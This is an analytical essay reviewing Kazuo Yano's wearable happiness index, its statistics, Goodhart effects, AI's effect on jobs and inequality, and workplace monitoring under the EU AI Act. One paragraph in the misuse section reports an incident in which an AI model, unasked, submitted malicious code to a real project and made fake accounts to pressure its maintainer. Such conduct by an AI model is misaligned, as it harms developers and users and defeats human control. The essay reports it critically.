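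In 2016, Yano told Japan SPOTLIGHT that AI had understood human happiness. This was not just a loose translation, because he had written nearly the same thing in Japanese that April, saying that his group had enabled AI to understand people's happiness by connecting the sensors to H.

*Use of Human Big Data to Help Improve Productivity in Service Businesses* (Tsuji, Omori and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of H in which about 40 planning staff at the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ wore badges for three weeks. The researchers used H to look for what explained the daily rise and fall of the index. According to H's analysis, the index was higher on days with many conversations under five minutes, especially among people in their thirties. It was also higher when colleagues interrupted the desk work of experienced staff, and when newer staff could work undisturbed. On the day after an office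 party, the index was higher when conversations were fewer and longer.

The researchers suggested that people are tired after a party and work better without constant switching. One would expect such explanations from somebody who understands happiness, but H had supplied only a list of behaviours that rose and fell with a number. Some of those correlations may also be accidental, since the published table crosses 13 types of employee with 15 behaviours, and about ten of the 195 combinations would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

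Later versions turned such findings into messages. The examples in Hitachi (2017) are advice to have more chats of under five minutes with Mr A today, and advice that the morning is a good time to see Ms B, the boss. H searched for ways to raise an index that Yano's group had found to be a possible sign of happiness. The advice might be useful, but H would give the same advice if the index measured restlessness, and nothing in its data would reveal the mistake.

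### One scale for everyone

Yano's broadest law is that a single scale measures happiness for every person in every job. He argues in the essay that a correlation of 0.94 rules out the idea that happiness differs between companies or regions, but it does not, because all the data came from Japan and everyone answered the same questions.

Yano told Kubota that what makes people happy varies with culture and personality, but the bodily response is the same in everyone: blood vessels and muscles relax or tighten, and hormones and immune substances change. He thinks this response evolved because humans survived by cooperating. In his 2021 slides for Hitachi, he goes further and defines happiness as these biochemical changes, an inner signal that helps keep the body in balance.

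This may be right about hormones, but the badge measures how long people at work keep moving, which depends on the length of meetings, the layout of the office and whether it is polite to walk over to a colleague's desk. Answers to the questionnaire may also differ between cultures. Lee and colleagues found that triangles were most closely related to bodily complaints such as restless sleep, and noted that Asians tend to report depression in bodily terms more than Westerners do. Yano's claim would be easy to test by comparing the index with local questionnaires in several countries.

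Yano's evolutionary account of happiness raises a problem for using it as a goal. If happiness evolved as a signal that people are cooperating well, it is valuable partly because it is accurate. A system that made people feel happier without improving how they treat each other would hide poor cooperation.

### When the index becomes the target

Goodhart's law applies especially strongly here because H gives advice about the same behaviour that Hitachi uses to calculate the index. A short chat interrupts a long spell of typing and may start a walk across the room, so it can change the mix of spells of movement, and therefore the score, whether or not anyone feels better. This may partly explain the larger rise in the index that Hitachi reported in departments that used the advice more. The high correlation between the index and the questionnaire came from offices where nobody was yet trying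 to raise the index, and it may not hold once people try.

Yano understands the human side of this problem, which is why the app doesn't ask users to report results. But the 2015 paper recommends using the index to assess managers and decide promotions. It also proposes that H should write individual performance targets that give credit for helping others, as baseball does for a sacrifice bunt. At the call centre, it helped when operators chatted during breaks. It is doubtful that chatting to improve one's score would have the same effect as chatting because one likes one's colleagues.

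Yano could answer that the index is hard to fake, since few people can control the rhythm of their movements all day. That is a reasonable defence against individual cheating, but not against a manager or a machine rearranging everybody's day to raise the number.

The risk grows when the index replaces a slower measure. The 2015 paper suggests that a regional health service could use the index as its outcome and adjust its policies daily, instead of waiting years to see whether a policy lengthens healthy life. The service would then quickly learn how to change people's movements, but might not find out for years whether they were any healthier. It would be safer to keep an independent check that nobody is rewarded for improving, such as an anonymous survey, together with figures for sick leave and resignations.

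### Happiness that pays

Yano argues that pursuing happiness and selling more go together, though many critics will suspect that a company which measures happiness in order to sell more does not really treat it as the final goal. He and his co-authors write of a "trinity" of physical activity, happiness and productivity. Following the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, they place happiness in a narrow range between boredom and anxiety, where the work is difficult but within reach, and they reject the idea that happy workers are merely comfortable.

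This is plausible for many jobs, and it is good news if employers have a selfish reason to treat people well. But the definition also suits employers, because it makes little allowance for workers who would be happier doing less. It also covers only people who wear the badge, which leaves out those who answered the call centre's unwanted calls, though some of the extra orders may have left them worse off.

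Happiness and money rose together in the call centre, the shops and the sales departments, so these examples don't show which Yano would put first. If ending evening calls made the staff happier but reduced the company's orders by 5%, the company should accept the loss according to the ranking he gave Japan SPOTLIGHT. A manager who had bought the system because of the 27% figure would probably keep the evening calls.

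## Jobs, misuse and personal data

A company that uses AI to raise its sales may also use it to employ fewer people. Yano has argued against this worry since 2016, and his argument begins with the board game Go.

### AlphaGo as people against people

In his 2016 essay in Hitachi Hyoron, Yano objects to two statements he kept hearing and thought misleading, that machines now beat humans at Go and that humans will have to compete with machines. He replies that people also won the Go match, because the winning side were people who had made computers learn from past games and from tens of millions more that the computers played against each other. Yano adds that nobody is troubled when a car goes faster than the sprinter Usain Bolt, or feels beaten by a search engine. People use cars and search engines as tools, and he expected them to stop seeing AI as an opponent once they used it too.

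Yano is right that people built AlphaGo and deserve the credit for it, as they would deserve the blame if it did harm. But workers can take little comfort from this. A translator whose company replaces them with software has lost to the people who made and bought it, but is still out of work.

The human contribution to the winning side also shrank quickly. In the 2025 Hitachi interview about FIRA, Yano recalls that AlphaGo Zero appeared a year after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and that it started with only the rules and the goal of winning. People still wrote the program, but it did not need records of earlier players' games.

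AlphaGo's development team had no players of professional strength. Yano concluded from this that if people can solve a problem by learning from data, without knowing the field, then the know-how that workers build up in each field will lose value relative to data.

### Specialised, standardised and amplified workers

Yano divides the history of work into three stages, each with its own kind of machine and worker. The first stage, from 1769, had machines that convert energy and the *specialised worker*, who became good at one part of a divided job. Yano associates this stage with the economist Adam Smith. The second, from about 1940, had computers and the *standardised worker*, who follows others' best practice, as in Taylor's factories. In the third, from about 2010, machines that learn make possible the *amplified worker*, who draws on far more data than anyone could read and adapts when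 circumstances change.

The management writer Peter Drucker said that the productivity of manual work in manufacturing rose fiftyfold in the twentieth century, and he hoped for the same rise in knowledge work in the twenty-first. Yano expects amplified workers to achieve this. In the second stage a nurse, for example, adapts to the procedure and the computer, while in the third the computer adapts to her, and she makes her own judgements and answers for the results.

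Taylor's methods had already made veterans easier to replace. Yano expects AI to reduce the value of know-how further, yet he ends the essay by saying that human experience and intuition will be very useful in deciding which problems to solve. That helps people who get to make those decisions, but the pickers in Hitachi's warehouse received a list from H every morning. H learned from their improvisations, which Taylor would not have wanted, but otherwise their work looked much like the second stage.

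In early 2024 *Works*, a magazine of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, published an Amazon delivery driver's account of an app that had doubled the number of parcels. The driver thought AI was there to make people overwork. The account shows how software can help an employer get more work from a worker without giving the worker more decisions to make, though one complaint can't show how common this is across the industry.

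### Will AI take jobs?

Yano told Japan SPOTLIGHT in 2016 that he wanted to clear up misunderstandings that might turn people against AI, such as those about job losses. His view had shifted by 2025, when he told Hitachi that some jobs are not very human, so AI will probably take them and that is fine, although amplifying people matters more. He did not explain who decides which jobs are not very human, or what people who earn their living from them should do next.

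The economist Tomohiro Inoue (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and earlier machines, on which Yano's three stages are also based. Economists often point out that the steam engine caused only local and temporary unemployment. Inoue answers that AI becomes more like a person as it improves, whereas a steam engine never does. If he is right, AI may already be learning to do the jobs that people would move to after it replaces them.

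In his slides for a Japanese ministry, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Ways of working in the society of 2050"), Inoue recalls his 2016 forecast that general-purpose AI would arrive around 2030. He means AI that can do most of what an average worker does on a computer. He fears that companies will then produce more than people can afford to buy, and recommends a basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

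Early evidence on employment is mixed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found practically no effect of chatbots on pay or working hours in 11 Danish occupations up to 2024. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks rather than assist people, so Yano's distinction between replacing and amplifying is useful. But experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, the opposite of what one would expect if know-how were the first thing to lose value.

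Both studies describe a time when AI could do much less than it can now. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At the time, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, in November 2026, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

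This doesn't mean that 41% of freelancers have lost their work, because clients still have to trust the agent, explain what they want and check the result. But freelancers sell finished projects, and when an agent can complete two in five to a professional standard, it is hard to keep calling the fear of job loss a misunderstanding.

### Inequality

When Japan SPOTLIGHT asked whether a knowledge society would widen the gap between the highly educated and everyone else, Yano said that AI had nothing to do with it. He argued that a free economy will always produce unequal incomes, because people differ in ability, in their parents' wealth and in their luck with connections, and that only deliberate restrictions can make incomes more equal.

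This shows that AI isn't the only cause of inequality, but it could still be one. Suppose a company pays ten translators ¥5 million a year each, and software costing ¥5 million lets five of them do the same work. The company's costs fall from ¥50 million to ¥30 million. The saving goes to its owners or customers, and five translators lose their income, even though nobody's freedom has changed. But the outcome depends on demand. If lower prices bring in twice as many orders, the company can keep all ten translators, as Yano hopes.

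In his essay, Yano takes the idea of a general-purpose technology from *The Second Machine Age* (2014) by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Reading that book might have made him more cautious, since several chapters describe how digital technology widens the gaps between workers, and between workers and owners.

Three months earlier, he had said something quite different in the Hitachi Hyoron dialogue, telling Ataka that the final goal of AI research was to raise productivity so much that the new wealth would close the world's gaps. Ataka mentioned the common objection that only large companies could benefit. Yano disagreed, arguing that AI would show companies far more options than ordinary business thinking does, so more companies could find a place where they are useful to others. He may have meant gaps between countries or companies in the dialogue and between personal incomes in the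 interview, but he did not say so.

AI can narrow some gaps between workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant. The agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced ones about 30% more, while the best gained little. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their methods. The study is good evidence for amplification, and it had the comparison group that Yano's call-centre figures lack. It also supports his forecast about know-how, since a beginner with the assistant needs less of it. But workers whose skills become more equal may not be paid more equally, and the experts may never receive anything for what the software learned from them.

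### Generative AI at work

Yano's recent remarks are more about teams than about individual jobs. Hitachi has published a multi-part dialogue between him and Shinya Nakayama, the head of Rakuten University, which trains merchants who sell through the online retailer Rakuten. The first part, *「三角形のつながり」で、変化する時代を生きる* ("Living in changing times through triangular connections"), is about how people can work well together when they also work with generative AI. Elsewhere, Hitachi introduces the dialogue with the idea that memorising correct answers matters less than asking good questions and experimenting with colleagues. The fourth part, *フロー理論に学ぶ幸せのあり方* ("What flow theory teaches about happiness"), is about using generative AI to reach flow, a state of absorption between boredom and anxiety.

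A good test of AI at work is whether people still experience flow. A job becomes dull if the software does the difficult part and leaves a person to check its output, and stressful if the employer uses the time saved to demand more. In either case the team may produce more while its members are less happy, which would contradict Yano's claim that happiness and productivity rise together.

In the 2025 interview about FIRA, Yano says ordinary language models contain an enormous amount of knowledge but lack creativity, which he defines as combining knowledge from different fields to give it new meaning. He designed FIRA's arguing characters to work in a similar way to Renaissance Florence, where the Medici family and the guilds brought painters, architects and philosophers together. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the complaint that they generally lack creativity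 is no longer convincing. Yano's other complaint, that models give smooth, inoffensive answers, may still be fair for questions about management.

Yano says that AI merely substitutes for people if it only makes judgements within limits they set, and that it has to learn and develop by itself to amplify them. This distinction is odd because an employer can also replace staff with self-developing AI, probably more easily, since it needs less guidance.

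The same AI software can amplify one person and replace another. Yano describes FIRA, for example, as 600 excellent subordinates who never get tired, and as the best consultant a manager could have. A manager who believes him will hire fewer consultants and may ask fewer colleagues for advice.

### Misuse and regulation

In their 2016 dialogue, Ataka raised the possibility of machines hostile to humans, and Yano answered that ethics would become more important. He said that people can use any tool well or badly, so nobody can make a technology that is impossible to misuse, and that AI is no different. Still, he thought society would have to regulate AI in some way.

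Ataka compared this to the control of genetic engineering and mentioned institutes in Boston and Oxford that were studying the risks of AI. He thought Japan should start something similar. Yano wanted a forum that included people with no connection to AI research. More fundamentally, he said, it might be necessary to find mechanisms that make it harder for people to misuse technology and for research to run out of control.

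Yano imagines research, rather than machines, running out of control here. This fits the view of AI as a tool, in which the danger always comes from people. He did not suggest a particular mechanism, rule or regulator. When Japan SPOTLIGHT asked about wider discussion and international cooperation on risk, he simply agreed that both were needed.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No user had asked it to do this. Rules against misuse would not have prevented it, because they apply to people who give harmful instructions. Preventing it requires limits on what the system can do by itself.

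### AI as an immune system

Ataka was more immediately worried about AI in cyberattacks. Yano replied that defenders could use it too, and that people had already asked him for AI that would protect them from wrongdoing as an immune system does. He thinks AI should imitate the immune system rather than the brain, to which most people compare it. He said the immune system has a limited number of genes but can deal with threats it has never encountered. It lets an unknown invader about halfway in, learns from it how to make antibodies, and repels it the next time, without help from the brain.

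Immunologists describe the process a little differently. The body randomly shuffles pieces of genes to make a huge variety of immune cells, and an infection causes the cells that happen to fit it to multiply. Before that, the body destroys many of the cells that would attack its own tissue. Yano leaves out this step, but a defensive AI would badly need a similar safeguard. Without one, a program that fights threats on its own might lock a hospital's doctors out of their records, much as an autoimmune disease damages healthy organs.

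Computer scientists had worked on this long before. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues generated random detectors, threw away those that matched a computer's normal data, and used the rest to look for suspicious changes.

Yano told Japan SPOTLIGHT that attackers also use AI, so the struggle might end up as AI against AI. The immune system he describes would have the same weakness he sees in AI's handling of earthquakes, a lack of prior data, because it learns from a first attack, which the target has to survive. It should work well against frequent small attacks but would be of little use against a new kind of attack that shuts down a power grid.

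### What Yano says about privacy

Yano says very little about protecting personal data. The 2016 essay, the dialogue with Ataka and the interviews with Japan SPOTLIGHT and Kubota all deal with data about employees, but he doesn't mention consent or privacy in any of them. He doesn't explain whether employees may refuse to wear the badge, who can see their records or how long the company keeps them. Scientific journals normally require researchers to obtain consent, but that requirement doesn't bind a company that buys the finished product.

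Yano began wearing a sensor on his left wrist on 16 March 2006, and the essay includes a coloured chart of seven years of its readings. The chart shows how irregularly he slept, when he travelled abroad and how his lectures on AI multiplied in 2015. Even a simple motion sensor can distinguish walking, which involves about two movements a second, from writing email, which involves about 0.8. Yano led the project and chose to publish his chart, but a junior employee might not want a manager to have one like it.

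Yano told Kubota that he keeps work reports out of the app to protect members from appraisal. He also said that, as a manager, he can tell from the messages of encouragement what his staff are thinking and what condition they are in, which ordinary work reports don't show him. He presents this as an advantage, but it conflicts with his first aim, because employees who know that the boss reads their messages may well start watching their words again and writing cheerful messages.

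Critics of workplace monitoring usually start with the unequal positions of employer and employee. In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that employees can almost never consent freely, because they depend on the employer. Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz argue in *Limitless Worker Surveillance* (2017) that American law does little to limit monitoring, and they look closely at productivity apps and wellness programmes. A happiness badge, like a wellness programme, is hard to refuse because it is supposed to benefit the worker.

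It is also unclear how much employers gain from monitoring workers. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples of workers. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but they did find slightly more stress among monitored workers. Monitoring workers to calculate a happiness index could therefore make them somewhat less happy.

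Yano suspects that every workplace has people who lift their colleagues' mood and results, and that appraisals tend to overlook them. He argues that sensor data could bring them recognition. But a company can only reward these people if it examines data about individuals, which is the intrusion that critics object to.

### Would the European ban apply?

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer a person's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It covers inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban would matter to any company that wanted to use the happiness index in Europe, though it doesn't apply to an office in Tokyo.

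The European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, make the ban more specific. They treat inferences from body movements or typing patterns as biometric, but not inferences from the content of a written text. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring of well-being, or software for detecting burnout or depression at work. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

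The happiness index uses body movement, and the Act's preamble lists happiness among the emotions covered. A medical defence would probably fail too, even though Yano's group tested the index against a depression questionnaire. Hitachi's best defence is that the index describes a group, while the Act refers to the emotions of a "natural person". The guidelines make a similar distinction for crowd control, where a system may estimate the general mood of a place without inferring what any individual feels. The index's weakness as a measure of one person's happiness would support this defence.

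A monthly figure for a department of 200 people, with the individual records deleted, would therefore probably be legal under this ban. The system in Yano's 2016 essay is much harder to defend, because it uses each employee's behaviour to advise them on raising their own happiness and that of the people around them. A score for a team of three would also come close to describing each member.

Happiness Planet's current products raise fewer problems. FIRA needs no sensor, and the messages in the app are written, although the app has also used behavioural data to calculate a daily happiness score for organisations. Even where the ban does not apply, the Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. Employers using such a system must tell workers about it and have people oversee it. They must also follow EU data protection law, whether or not the system is high-risk.
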